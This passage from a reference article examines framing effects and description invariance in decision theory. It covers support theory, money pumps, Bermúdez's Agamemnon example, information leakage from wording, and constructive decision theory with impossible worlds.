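This is a serious problem for a theory of choice, because an expected value needs weights that add up to 1. The effect also appears in choices. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also mentioned four more serious conditions. This is weaker evidence than the judgements about the actress, because the students may have taken the longer list as a hint.

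Tversky and Koehler did not think people should reason this way. In a passage that Ahn and Ergin quote, they call the principle that different descriptions of an event should get the same probability "normatively unassailable but practically unachievable", because nobody can think of every relevant possibility.

### Expected utility over listed events

Ahn and Ergin turn support theory into a theory of choice. In their model, an agent chooses between lists of what it will get in each case. One of their examples compares two health insurance contracts. The first has a $500 deductible for surgery. The second has a $500 deductible for laminotomy, a back operation, and a $500 deductible for other surgeries. The cover is the same, but someone who had never thought about laminotomies might pay more for the second contract.

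A list divides the possible states into exclusive events that cover every case, which is called a *partition*. The agent gives each event E a weight ν(E), and its credence in a listed event is that event's share of the total weight on the list:

P(Eᵢ) = ν(Eᵢ) / (ν(E₁) + ... + ν(Eₙ))

It then maximises expected utility as usual. The credences add up to 1 however long the list is. But the weight of "surgery" need not equal the combined weight of "laminotomy" and "other surgery", so splitting an event can change its probability.

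Suppose a policy pays $7,000 for any surgery and the customer cares only about the expected payment. The weights are 1 for surgery, 0.5 for laminotomy, 1 for other surgery and 9 for no surgery. If the policy lists only "surgery" and "no surgery", the probability of surgery is 1/10 and the policy is worth $700. If it lists laminotomy separately, the probability is 1.5/10.5, or 1/7, and the policy is worth $1,000.

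The model also reproduces a famous mistake by the mathematician Jean d'Alembert, who thought that the chance of at least one head in two coin tosses was 2/3. He treated three cases as equally likely: heads on the first toss, heads only on the second, and no heads. An agent that gives every event a weight of 1 would agree with him. But if someone offered it a bet on heads followed by tails, it would have to split the first case in two, and it would then get the correct answer of 3/4.

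Ahn and Ergin keep the standard axioms of expected utility for each partition. Under any one description, the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and an observer could not tell the agent from an ordinary expected utility maximiser. They drop *Partition Independence*, which says that a preference between two options must not depend on how finely the description divides the states. They prove that adding this axiom restores ordinary expected utility.

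They replace it with a version of Savage's *sure-thing principle*. If two options give the same results whenever E is false, the choice between them must not depend on what those results are or on how finely the list divides the cases where E is false. For a series of increasingly fine descriptions, this principle and the standard axioms hold if and only if the agent has weights of the kind described above. So the credences are not arbitrary. Mentioning laminotomies can change the probability of surgery, but not how probable a broken arm is relative to a broken leg.

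Ahn and Ergin assume that someone who compares two lists has read both and therefore considers every event that either mentions. If the customer sees the two descriptions of the $7,000 policy side by side, the finer partition applies to both, so both are worth $1,000. The customer will pay more for the longer description when it appears alone, but will not prefer it to the shorter one in a direct comparison. The model therefore describes people who have overlooked something, but not someone who has noticed an equivalence and still prefers one wording.

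The drawback is that choices can go in a circle when the description changes from one comparison to the next. Suppose F is the $7,000 policy and G is a policy that pays $7,000 for a laminotomy and $6,990 for any other surgery, so its list has to mention laminotomies. With the weights above, G is worth about $999. The third option is $850 in cash.

| Choice | Events considered | Values | The customer takes |
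|---|---|---|---|
| F or cash | surgery, no surgery | $700 and $850 | cash |
| Cash or G | laminotomy, other surgery, no surgery | $850 and $999 | G |
| G or F | laminotomy, other surgery, no surgery | $999 and $1,000 | F |

The customer prefers cash to F, G to cash, and F to G. Valuing each policy only under its own description would avoid this circle, but the customer would then value G at $999 and F at $700, even though F never pays less than G. *Framing in Expected Utility and Ambiguity Models* (Kopylov, 2015) describes the general trade-off. Beliefs that depend on the pair of options being compared are inconsistent with transitivity, while those that depend only on the option being evaluated violate monotonicity, the principle that an option is at least as good as another if it does at least as well in every state.

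In Ahn and Ergin's model, the way a list describes an event affects the agent's credences but not the utility of the result the event leads to. This fits the medical experiments well, but not every case. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, review experiments in which people choose between splitting money equally among three participants and producing a larger but unequal total. More people choose the equal split if it is labeled "more fair", and more choose the larger total if it is labeled "more generous". The participants choose the allocation themselves, so uncertainty about which events will happen is unlikely to explain the difference. The labels are not logically equivalent, so these experiments don't directly test invariance. But an agent that valued one of two equivalent wordings for its own sake would also need utilities that depend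 on the words, which Ahn and Ergin's model doesn't allow.

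## Sure losses and the defence of framing

An agent that values two equivalent sentences differently will pay to exchange one for the other. The concert organiser, who valued one wording of the seating guarantee at 12 and the other at 8, could lose money by paying to exchange the second wording for the first.

1. The organiser has a contract in which a ticket agency guarantees A', "no guest without a seat has paid", and values it at 8.
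2. A trader offers to replace it with a contract that guarantees A, "every guest who has paid has a seat", for a fee of 1.
3. The organiser compares 12 − 1 = 11 with 8 and accepts.
4. On the night, the agency has to do exactly what the old contract required. The organiser gets the same concert and has lost the fee.

This is a *sure loss*, a loss that a set of accepted trades produces however the world turns out. Philosophers call such a set a *Dutch book* if the trades are bets, and a *money pump* if the trader can keep repeating them. They often treat accepting either as a sign of irrationality.

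### One fee per pair

The trader can't repeat this trade. The organiser now has the preferred wording and would want at least 4 to go back to the other one, which is more than the trader could earn by selling A again. If an agent's preferences are stable, its loss on a pair of equivalent sentences can't exceed the difference in their values. Adding more wordings makes little difference. If an agent values four versions of a guarantee at 8, 9, 11 and 12, the trader can sell three upgrades, but the fees still total less than 4.

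The limit disappears if the values have no ceiling, because every sentence has infinitely many equivalents. Suppose an agent adds a point for every pair of "nots" at the front of a sentence, so that "not not A" is worth one point more than A. A trader who charges half a point per pair can sell the agent longer and longer contracts forever, even though the agent's preferences never change and it never holds the same contract twice.

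With only two wordings, a money pump works only if the wording changes back for free or the agent's preference reverses. Suppose the contract lets the trader substitute any logically equivalent text. The trader charges the organiser a fee of 1 for wording A, changes it to A', and then charges for A again. After twelve rounds, the organiser has paid as much as the contract ever seemed worth. But an organiser who foresees this won't pay even the first fee, because a contract that will soon be changed to A' is worth only 8.

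Ahn and Ergin's insurance customer, who preferred cash to policy F, policy G to cash, and F to G, is an example of a reversal. A trader who charges 50 cents per exchange makes $1.50 each time the customer goes from F to cash to G and back to F, as long as the customer forgets about laminotomies before exchanging F for cash again.

Real gamblers have lost money in a similar way. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, describe experiments by Lichtenstein and Slovic with pairs of bets like these:

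- an 80% chance of winning $2 and a 20% chance of losing $1
- a 20% chance of winning $9 and an 80% chance of losing 50 cents

Both bets have an expected value of $1.40. In a casino, 81% of the people who preferred to play the safer bet set a higher selling price on the riskier one. Some kept paying the experimenters to switch between the bets without ever playing them. The experimenters changed the question rather than the description of the bets, but the money pump worked for the same reason. People ranked the bets in opposite orders depending on which question they were asked, and they acted on both rankings.

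### When only the trader knows the logic

The organiser paid the fee because they hadn't noticed the equivalence. We can see what the trader had to know by turning the organiser's credences, 0.5 in A and 0.45 in A', into bets. The organiser will pay $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if A is true. They will also sell a ticket that pays $100 if A' is true for $45.

| Case | Organiser's credence | Gain on the A ticket | Gain on the A' ticket | Total |
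|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.45 | $50 | −$55 | −$5 |
| Both false | 0.5 | −$50 | $45 | −$5 |
| A true, A' false | 0.05 | $50 | $45 | $95 |

The organiser's expected gain is 0.95 × (−5) + 0.05 × 95 = 0, so the bets look fair. But the last row is impossible, so the organiser is certain to lose $5.

In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used bets like these to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability. The usual version of the argument excludes bookmakers who know more than the bettor, since anyone can lose to a bookmaker who already knows who won the race. A bookmaker who is sure of winning against the organiser does know more, namely that the last row is impossible. If we exclude this bookmaker, there is no Dutch book. Allowing the bookmaker assumes that the organiser should already have known the logic, so the argument presupposes the logical omniscience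 it was supposed to prove.

Hacking's remedy was to count as possible anything the agent does not know to be false. By that standard, the last row is possible for the organiser, and the bets are not a sure loss from their point of view.

There is still a difference between logic and racing results. The organiser could have discovered the equivalence by thinking for a minute, without any new evidence. That makes the loss more embarrassing, but the fault is in how little the organiser thought before spending money, and how much thought is reasonable depends on the fee and the difficulty of the proof. (Logical induction accordingly considers only exploiters with limited computing power.)

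Not every agent that misses an equivalence has this excuse. Fisher (2023) gives two examples in *Description invariance*. A history student admires Cicero's speeches but not Tully's, without knowing that Cicero was Tully. The student thinks these were two orators who gave different speeches, so the two ratings are consistent. A shopper tries on a yellow dress without knowing that Givenchy made it, and would rate its fit higher if the shop assistant called it "the Givenchy one". The shopper is ignorant too, but has already tried the dress on, and the brand doesn't affect how well it fits.

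Fisher concludes that an agent should value a thing equally under two descriptions unless three conditions hold: the agent doesn't know that they describe the same thing, it thinks they might describe things with different properties, and those properties would justify different values. The organiser thinks A might be true without A', which would bring in extra money, and so meets all three conditions. An organiser who preferred A just because it sounded more confident would fail the third. Fisher admits in a note that logical omniscience may still be a problem, since an agent could violate the principle just by failing to work out what its beliefs imply.

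Tversky and Kahneman proposed a stricter test. If someone would see on reflection that two descriptions present the same problem, their choices should agree even if they haven't reflected. Fisher objects that people may read a sentence differently when they see it next to another. "The player made 40% of his shots" could mean "at least 40%" on its own but "exactly 40%" beside "he missed 60%". This is a fair point about everyday English, but it doesn't help the organiser, whose sentences mean the same thing whether they are read alone or together. A better objection in the organiser's case is that the test doesn't limit how much reflection it requires.

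So the organiser's loss shows ignorance, not irrationality.

### Agamemnon's two descriptions

An agent that has a proof of the equivalence and still pays for A is harder to assess. It loses the fee but gets the wording it wanted, much as someone might pay extra for a contract on thick paper. Calling the fee a sure loss assumes that the wording is worth nothing to the agent, which is the point in dispute. The trade alone therefore doesn't show whether such a preference makes sense.

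The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that a rational agent can knowingly value the same outcome differently under two descriptions. His main example in *Rational framing effects* (2022), an article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, comes from Aeschylus. Agamemnon is leading a fleet to Troy, but there is no wind, and the only remedy is to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Bermúdez attributes two preferences to him:

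- He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people.
- He prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter.

Bermúdez calls preferences *quasi-cyclical* when an agent prefers an outcome under one description to some alternative, and prefers that alternative to the same outcome under another description, while knowing that both descriptions fit. Agamemnon has such preferences, and he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

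Bermúdez does not extend this defence to the classic framing experiments, where he thinks people usually miss the equivalence and revise their preferences when someone points it out. His argument is about complicated decisions, in which the agent has to work out what the options are and what matters about them. A preference needs a reason, and each description brings out some reasons and hides others. Someone who thinks of the sacrifice only as obedience will miss what is terrible about it. A rational agent should therefore consider the decision under several descriptions, and may form a different preference under each. He says that these preferences "inherit the rationality of the process that generated them".

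This last step is doubtful. A juror who listens carefully may find each lawyer convincing in turn, but it doesn't follow that the juror should believe both.

Agamemnon's descriptions are not logically equivalent either, because a man can murder his daughter without a goddess asking him to. Another of Bermúdez's examples comes closer. People are more willing to wait for money when the choice is between "$5 today and $0 in a month" and "$0 today and $10 in a month" than when the experimenter leaves out the zeros. Anyone who compares the two versions can see that they are equivalent, but the result doesn't show that people who have compared them still want to answer them differently.

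*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* lists 27 commentaries on the article. In his reply, *Frames and rationality* (2022), Bermúdez divides them into those that apply his idea to new cases, those that refine it and those that object.

The obvious objection is that Agamemnon's preferences are cyclical, since he prefers the sacrifice to its alternative and the alternative to the sacrifice. Bermúdez anticipates this in the original article. He answers that nobody chooses between bare outcomes, and that the objects of preference are outcomes under a description. Agamemnon has three of these, and he ranks them without a cycle.

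This answer gives Agamemnon a consistent ranking but does not settle what he should do. He can either kill Iphigenia or refuse, and killing her is at both the top and the bottom of his ranking, under different descriptions. Bermúdez objects to cyclical preferences because the agent will always prefer something else to whatever it chooses, and this is true of Agamemnon too. He would also be easy to exploit. A priest could charge him for permission to make the sacrifice, remind him that Iphigenia is his daughter, charge him to cancel it, and then remind him of the goddess. The organiser could lose money repeatedly only by signing a careless contract, but Agamemnon already accepts both descriptions, so the priest can move him from one to the other with a reminder. Fisher reaches a similar conclusion in the title of a commentary, *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents'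 rationality*.

Bermúdez's account of self-control also lacks a general rule for choosing between descriptions. Suppose someone prefers another drink to a clear head in the morning, but prefers "having successfully resisted the drink" to the drink. According to Bermúdez, this person maximises utility by going home sober. That is correct under the second description, but under the first they maximise utility by drinking.

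Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, has a simpler explanation. The drinker had left out the value of resisting temptation, which was always part of going home sober, whatever the drinker called it. Agamemnon's two preferences hold only when other things are equal. Someone who prefers coffee to tea can consistently choose tea when the coffee is watery and overpriced. In the same way, Agamemnon can generally prefer failing his fleet to murdering his daughter, and still decide to sacrifice her after considering the goddess and the war. Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, similarly accuse Bermúdez of confusing preferences over specific outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes.

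This is probably the best reply to Bermúdez. His article answers it by saying that some decisions involve values the agent can't combine under one description, so there may be no preference that takes everything into account. But then Agamemnon's preferences are *incomplete*, meaning that he neither prefers one act to the other nor finds them exactly equal.

*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) explains how incomplete preferences can produce framing effects. Suppose someone compares products on two scores and thinks a point on the first is worth somewhere between two and three points on the second. They should prefer a product with scores of 5 and 5 to one with 4 and 6. But they have no preference between 5 and 5 and 4 and 7.5, because the lost point could be worth more or less than the 2.5 points gained. If the way a shop describes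 this second pair changes which product they choose, neither choice is a mistake.

Such a person can still suffer a sure loss. They could exchange a product with scores of 5 and 5.2 for the one with 4 and 7.5, and then exchange that for the one with 5 and 5. Each exchange is permissible, but they end up with a worse product than they started with. They can avoid this by remembering their first choice and sticking to it, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest that people often do something like this. None of this requires the person to value equivalent descriptions differently, because the gap in their preferences is between two products, however anyone describes them.

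Lau also suggests that the description can be part of what the agent chooses. There is evidence that people who believe intelligence can improve are more likely to succeed at learning, so whether a hard course is worth taking might depend on how the student thinks about it. But taking the course with that attitude and taking it without are different outcomes, even if they differ at first only in the student's head, so invariance allows them to have different values. Bermúdez also puts descriptions into the objects of preference, but he insists that the outcome is the same under both.

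An agent that pays for a favourite wording can use the same defence. "My contract contains these words" is true in some worlds and false in others, so an agent that follows Jeffrey's theory can value it like any other proposition. But one could excuse any framing effect this way, because a person who reads a different description always has at least a slightly different experience. Invariance then rules out nothing unless we also say which differences are worth caring about.

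### What a choice of words reveals

Another defence of framing starts from the fact that speakers usually have a reason for their choice of words. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two descriptions *information equivalent* if a listener can't infer anything relevant to the choice from the speaker's decision to use one of them. Logically equivalent descriptions are often not information equivalent.

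In one of their experiments, the researchers gave each participant a full cup of water and an empty one. They asked participants to pour water from one into the other and then put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" at the edge of the table. Both cups now contained the same amount, but participants asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started full than those asked for a half-full cup. Listeners also tend to infer that a glass described as half empty used to be full.

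McKenzie and colleagues also report two experiments by Leong and others that connect these inferences to framing effects. People thought a basketball player more valuable if he "made 40% of shots" than if he "missed 60% of shots". A second group guessed how well a typical player shoots, and their guesses were lower after they read the "made" wording. A third group saw both percentages instead of just one, along with one of the second group's guesses as background information. They rated the player more highly if the guess came from someone who had read "made". In the other experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller framing effect with the player, but the usual effect with a medical treatment.

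*Accounting for Framing-Effects* (Bourgeois-Gironde and colleagues, 2005) formulates this explanation in the Bolker-Jeffrey theory, partly because preferences in that theory are over propositions. "The doctor says that 85% survive" is a proposition just as "85% survive" is, and an agent can assign a credence and a desirability to each. *Framing effects as violations of extensionality* (Bourgeois-Gironde and Giraud, 2009) argues that framing effects are justified when the choice of wording conveys relevant information, and extends the analysis to theories other than expected utility.

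In an example with invented numbers, a patient knows that 85% of people survive a new treatment but not whether it is better or worse than the usual one. The patient gives each possibility a credence of 0.5. Taking the new treatment has a desirability of 10 if it is better and −5 if it is worse, and refusing it has a desirability of 0. The patient expects the doctor to say "85% survive" with probability 0.8 if the treatment is better and 0.4 if it is worse, and otherwise to say "15% die".

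| Doctor's words | Credence that the treatment is better | Desirability of having it |
|---|---|---|
| "85% survive" | 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 2/3 | 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 5 = 5 |
| "15% die" | 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1/4 | 1/4 × 10 − 3/4 × 5 = −1.25 |

The patient accepts the treatment after the first sentence and refuses it after the second. Both choices are reasonable, and neither violates invariance. Before the doctor speaks, the patient assigns a value of 2.5 both to having a treatment that 85% survive and to having one from which 15% die. The patient assigns different values only to the doctor saying the first sentence and the doctor saying the second, which can't both happen.

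The informational defence therefore shows that many experiments found no real violation, because the descriptions they compared gave different evidence. It doesn't give a reason to value equivalent sentences differently. A patient who knows that the doctor chose the wording by tossing a coin should give the same answer to either wording, and so should a patient who already knows how good the usual treatment is.

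The most famous framing experiment is harder to explain this way. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one programme was described as certain to save 200 people and the other as having a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain one. When the same programmes were described as 400 people certainly dying or a one-in-three chance of nobody dying, 78% chose the gamble. Each version describes both options in the same terms, so it isn't clear why the wording should be evidence for one of them. McKenzie and colleagues admit that nobody has established an informational explanation for this result.

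People may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". If so, the violation is again only apparent. The framing effect disappeared in an experiment by Kühberger that spelled out the certain option in full, with 200 people saved and 400 not saved. But McKenzie and colleagues doubt that "at least" can explain similar results with sums of money.

They also came close to testing noticed equivalence directly. Participants rated the fattiness of ground beef relative to other beef on the market, once labelled "85% lean" and once labelled "15% fat". About 45% gave different ratings. The researchers then showed everyone the two descriptions side by side and explained that only the wording differed, and just 15% of participants changed their answers. Another 2% did so after reading arguments for and against invariance.

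This may not show that people knowingly value descriptions, because the question was about other beef on the market and the wording could still be a clue to that. A similar experiment with the disease problem is more relevant, because the wording is less likely to be a clue there. Among the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension test on arguments for and against invariance, about a fifth chose differently under the two wordings. On a scale from −3 to 3, these people rated the reasonableness of doing so at 1.3 on average, and the arguments made almost no difference. So some people see the equivalence and still defend different choices, but they may think that both programmes are acceptable, not that 200 people being saved is better than 400 dying.

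### The order in which propositions come up

Gold and List explain framing without assuming that the agent has different attitudes to the equivalent sentences. They treat a choice as a decision whether to accept a *target proposition*, such as "the certain programme is better than the gamble". The agent also considers *background propositions*, which can be facts or principles. Its *initial disposition* on each proposition is the judgement it would make if it considered that proposition alone. The agent takes the propositions one at a time. If its disposition is consistent with what it has already accepted, it follows the disposition. If not, it accepts what its earlier decisions imply.

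The disease problem could go as follows, with T as the target proposition. Suppose the agent is disposed to accept all four of these:

- S: the certain programme saves 200 people.
- If S, then T, because one shouldn't gamble with lives one can save.
- D: the certain programme leaves 400 people to die.
- If D, then not T, because one shouldn't accept certain deaths when there is a chance of preventing them.

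If the word "saved" makes the agent start with the first two propositions, it accepts T. When it reaches the other two, it accepts D but has to reject "if D, then not T". If the word "die" makes it start with the last two, it rejects T and later has to give up "if S, then T".

The agent accepts both S and D whichever wording it reads, so it doesn't treat one description of the programme as more credible or more welcome than the other. The wording affects only the order, and the order determines which principle the agent gives up. This happens because the agent hasn't noticed that the four propositions cannot all be true, though any three of them can be true together. If it had worked out everything its dispositions imply, it would have found the conflict before it had to choose.

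In this model, an agent exhibits a framing effect if and only if different wordings lead it to consider the propositions in different orders and the order changes its decision. The second condition is a matter of logic and holds exactly when the agent's dispositions contain an inconsistency of this kind. Whether wording changes the order is an empirical question, but Gold and List think it can, and that their account fits some of what psychologists have observed.

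In the model, once the agent has accepted T, switching from "saved" to "die" won't change its mind, because its earlier decision overrules the second principle. This suggests that a trader could use a money pump to exploit the agent repeatedly only if the agent forgot its earlier decisions and started again with each offer. A language model does this if it meets each wording in a new conversation with no record of the last.

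## Expected utility for agents who miss equivalences

The concert organiser maximised expected utility, and lost money only because they gave some credence to something impossible. A version of expected utility theory that covers such agents would be useful, but Savage suspected there couldn't be one. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, quotes Savage's 1967 remark that dropping logical omniscience might "entail paradox, as I am inclined to believe but am unable to demonstrate".

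Lipman found a way to drop the assumption that agents recognize all logical equivalences, and the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern found another in *Constructive Decision Theory*. Their approach is more direct because their agents choose between pieces of text.

### Choices as programs

The theory starts with two finite lists. *Primitive tests* are statements that are either true or false, such as "the economy will be strong next year". *Primitive choices* are things the agent can do, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM". The words "not" and "and" build longer tests out of primitive ones, and any test t and choices a and b make a new choice:

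if t then a else b

These choices can be nested, as in "if the economy will be strong, buy shares; otherwise, if interest rates will fall, buy bonds; otherwise, keep the cash".

People usually encounter decisions as descriptions in words. Savage's states, outcomes and acts appear only when an analyst translates those descriptions. So when an experiment seems to show that people violate expected utility theory, the analyst may have mistranslated the descriptions.

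An *atom* is a complete set of answers to the primitive tests, so n tests produce 2ⁿ atoms. In each atom δ, a program a selects one primitive choice, written f_a(δ). The investment program above has two primitive tests and therefore four atoms. It selects shares in the two atoms where the economy is strong, bonds where the economy is weak and rates fall, and cash in the remaining atom.

The agent's theory, AX, is the set of tests it takes as axioms. The agent excludes atoms that contradict AX. For example, an investor who assumes that rates never fall in a strong economy considers three atoms instead of four.

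### Cancellation

The main axiom is *cancellation*. Suppose someone's plans for Saturday depend on the weather, and they have these preferences:

| Preferred plan | Less preferred plan |
|---|---|
| museum if it rains, café if it's dry | café if it rains, museum if it's dry |
| café if it rains, beach if it's dry | beach if it rains, café if it's dry |
| beach if it rains, museum if it's dry | museum if it rains, beach if it's dry |

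Cancellation explains why the third preference looks odd after the other two. If it rains, the plans on the left lead to one museum, one café and one beach, and so do the plans on the right. The same is true if it's dry. An agent that values a plan by adding up its value in each kind of weather must give the two columns the same total, so it can't prefer the left-hand plan in every row.

In general, take two lists of programs, a₁, ..., aₙ and b₁, ..., bₙ. Suppose that in every atom δ that AX allows, f_a₁(δ), ..., f_aₙ(δ) are the same primitive choices as f_b₁(δ), ..., f_bₙ(δ), each the same number of times but perhaps in a different order. Writing ⪰ for "is at least as good as", cancellation says that

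if a₁ ⪰ b₁, ..., aₙ₋₁ ⪰ bₙ₋₁, then bₙ ⪰ aₙ

Cancellation implies transitivity, because applying it to the lists a, b, c and b, c, a yields a ⪰ c whenever a ⪰ b and b ⪰ c. It also implies that the choice between "if t then a else c" and "if t then b else c" can't depend on c, which is a form of the sure-thing principle. But cancellation is stronger than these two conditions together. Blume, Easley and Halpern construct a ranking that satisfies both and still contains the pattern in the table.

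When each list contains only one program, there are no premises to check. If a and b select the same primitive choice in every atom that AX allows, cancellation implies that b ⪰ a. Swapping the two programs gives a ⪰ b, so the agent must be indifferent between them (Proposition 5 of the paper). Invariance is therefore required only for programs that the agent's own theory makes equivalent, and the agent may prefer either of two programs that are equivalent only under somebody else's theory.

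It may seem strange to expect people who miss simple equivalences to satisfy an axiom as demanding as cancellation. Even checking whether AX allows any atom where a given test is true is NP-complete. The 2021 revision of *Constructive Decision Theory* answers that an agent who maximises expected utility on its own picture of the world satisfies cancellation even if it has never heard of the axiom. That is true, but it gives no reason to think that people with blind spots do maximise expected utility on some picture of the world.

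### What the theorem delivers

Theorem 4 covers any set of programs built from "if", "then" and "else". If the agent can compare all of them, its preferences satisfy cancellation if and only if there are states, outcomes, a probability p and a utility u such that

a ⪰ b exactly when Σ p(s) · u(a(s)) ≥ Σ p(s) · u(b(s))

where a(s) is the outcome of program a in state s. The states can be the atoms that AX allows. If the agent can't compare some programs, a slightly stronger form of cancellation produces a set of probabilities and utilities instead of a single pair, and a ⪰ b when every pair in the set agrees.

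So the agent's preferences over text are enough to construct everything that Savage took as given. The proof has two steps:

1. Cancellation guarantees that there is a weight w(δ, c) for each atom δ and primitive choice c, such that one program is at least as good as another exactly when its weights add up to at least as much.
2. Choose any positive probabilities for the atoms, and treat "doing c when δ holds" as an outcome with utility w(δ, c) / p(δ). Multiplying this utility by the probability gives back the weight, so expected utility ranks the programs correctly.

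The probabilities in the second step are arbitrary. If surgery has a weight of 5 in some atom, the atom could have probability 0.5 and surgery utility 10, or the atom could have probability 0.1 and surgery utility 50. Blume, Easley and Halpern admit that the usual talk of beliefs and desires makes sense here only if something outside their theory justifies the choice of outcomes.

### Surgery or radiation

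The experiment by McNeil and colleagues that opened this reference used these figures for every 100 patients with lung cancer:

| | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

Another version gave the corresponding numbers of deaths, which were 10, 32 and 66 for surgery and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. 18% of people preferred radiation when they read about survival, compared with 44% when they read about deaths. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least a quarter of people would have chosen surgery after the first description and radiation after the second.

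In the constructive theory, each description is a long test. Call the survival description S and the mortality description M. Someone who reads about survival compares "if S then surgery else c" with "if S then radiation else c". Both give c when S is false, so only what happens when S is true matters. Without an axiom connecting living with dying, S and M are independent, and the agent might have the following attitudes (the numbers are illustrative).

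| Atom | Credence | Utility of surgery | Utility of radiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and M | 0.25 | 5 | 5 |
| S and not M | 0.25 | 10 | 4 |
| M and not S | 0.25 | 2 | 8 |
| Neither | 0.25 | not needed | not needed |

Given S, surgery is worth (5 + 10) / 2 = 7.5 and radiation is worth (5 + 4) / 2 = 4.5. Given M, surgery is worth 3.5 and radiation is worth 6.5. The patient chooses surgery under description S and radiation under description M, and maximises expected utility both times.

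A more sophisticated patient has axioms such as "90 live if and only if 10 die". These remove the two middle rows, and by Proposition 5 the patient must then make the same choice under both descriptions.

This represents the result neatly, but it is hard to believe that a quarter of people think 90 patients out of 100 might live without 10 dying. More likely, they could have done the subtraction but didn't. The theory doesn't distinguish between someone who can't work out an equivalence and someone who hasn't bothered to.

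A pension example in the 2021 revision is more convincing because the equivalence is less obvious. Benartzi and Thaler asked employees to divide their retirement savings between two funds. Fund A held only stocks. Fund B held only bonds in the first version of the survey, and half stocks and half bonds in the second. Many employees split their money equally in both versions, which puts half of it in stocks in the first but three quarters in the second. A person could easily fail to see that an equal split in the first version has the same result as putting everything in fund B in the second. But AX can contain only tests, so it can't include an axiom stating that these two programs have the same result. If the employee does know this, the theory can represent it only as indifference between the two programs.

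### Letting logic fail

So far, the agent may be ignorant about surgery and pension funds, but it knows the whole of propositional logic. For example, it can't distinguish these two tests:

- not ((not t₁ and not t₃) or (not t₂ and not t₃))
- (t₁ and t₂) or t₃

The long tests above are equivalent, though few people would notice without pen and paper. To allow for this, Blume, Easley and Halpern limit the tests that can appear in programs to some finite set and count any assignment of "true" and "false" to those tests as a state. One of the long tests can then be true in a state where the other is false. Such a state is an *impossible world*, a formal stand-in for a situation in which the laws of logic fail.

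The theorems still hold, with almost the same proofs. The proofs require each program to select one primitive choice in each state, and looking up whether each test is true is enough to determine that choice, however the tests are related to one another.

The organiser's two guarantees make a good example. A is "every guest who has paid has a seat", and A' is "no guest without a seat has paid". Suppose renting out the hall is worth 10 in every state, and compare two programs:

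- X: if A, put on the concert; otherwise, rent out the hall.
- Y: if A', put on the concert; otherwise, rent out the hall.

| State | Credence | Value of concert | X selects | Y selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A' both true | 0.45 | 8 | concert | concert |
| A true, A' false | 0.05 | 48 | concert | hall |
| Both false | 0.5 | not needed | hall | hall |

The second row is an impossible world. The expected utilities are

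X: 0.45 × 8 + 0.05 × 48 + 0.5 × 10 = 11

Y: 0.45 × 8 + 0.05 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 9.1

Renting out the hall regardless is worth 10. The organiser therefore prefers X to renting and renting to Y, although X and Y are logically equivalent. Once the organiser has a proof of the equivalence, the second row disappears and the other two credences rise in proportion. Both programs are then worth about 9.05.

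The table leaves out a fourth assignment, in which A' is true and A is false, because this organiser has noticed that A' implies A. Adding "if A' then A" to AX does not exclude this assignment, because in an impossible world that whole sentence can be true even though A' is true and A is false. A world in which every test is true, including both t and "not t", is compatible with every AX. The 2021 revision solves this with *generalised axioms*, each of which requires two sets of tests to hold in the same states. Here the axiom is that A and A' are both true in exactly the states where A' is true, so there is no state where A' is true and A is false.

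The same problem affects learning. Blume, Easley and Halpern show how an agent can update after it learns a test result or forms a new preference. But an organiser who learned only that the sentence "A if and only if A'" was true could still believe in the impossible row, so they would have to rule out the row itself.

### Lipman's and Cozic's impossible worlds

Using impossible worlds to model imperfect reasoners is a much older idea. Hintikka argued in 1975 that anyone who models knowledge with worlds must either accept logical omniscience or let some of the worlds be inconsistent. Lipman applied this to choice. In his example, someone can take either $100 or a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1 and contains $200 otherwise. If the digit isn't 1, the standard theory treats the box as a sure $200 and anyone who takes the $100 as irrational. But a real person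 who thinks each digit equally likely would value the box as a 90% chance of $200, and could sensibly prefer the $100 if they dislike risk.

The obvious remedy is to add impossible states to Savage's theory and change nothing else. Lipman has three objections to this:

- Savage's agent must compare every function from states to outcomes. If people can bet on each of the first 10,000 digits, there will be at least 100,000 states, only one of which is possible. It would be strange to model limited reasoners by giving them vastly more options to compare.
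- It isn't clear which impossible states to include. If the box contained 200 × 1 dollars and someone failed to work this out, the theory would need a state in which 200 × 1 isn't 200.
- Savage's axioms require sensible preferences given any information. Nobody has sensible preferences about three envelopes after learning that a contains $10 more than b, b contains $10 more than c, and c contains $10 more than a.

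Lipman therefore starts with the possible states and the usual acts, and considers how the agent's preferences change after learning different consistent information. Suppose the organiser would put on the concert after learning A but rent out the hall after learning A'. A and A' rule out the same possible states, so the organiser must have failed to see that they are equivalent. Lipman adds an impossible world where one is true and the other isn't. He derives the impossible worlds from the agent's preferences, just as other representation theorems derive probabilities and utilities.

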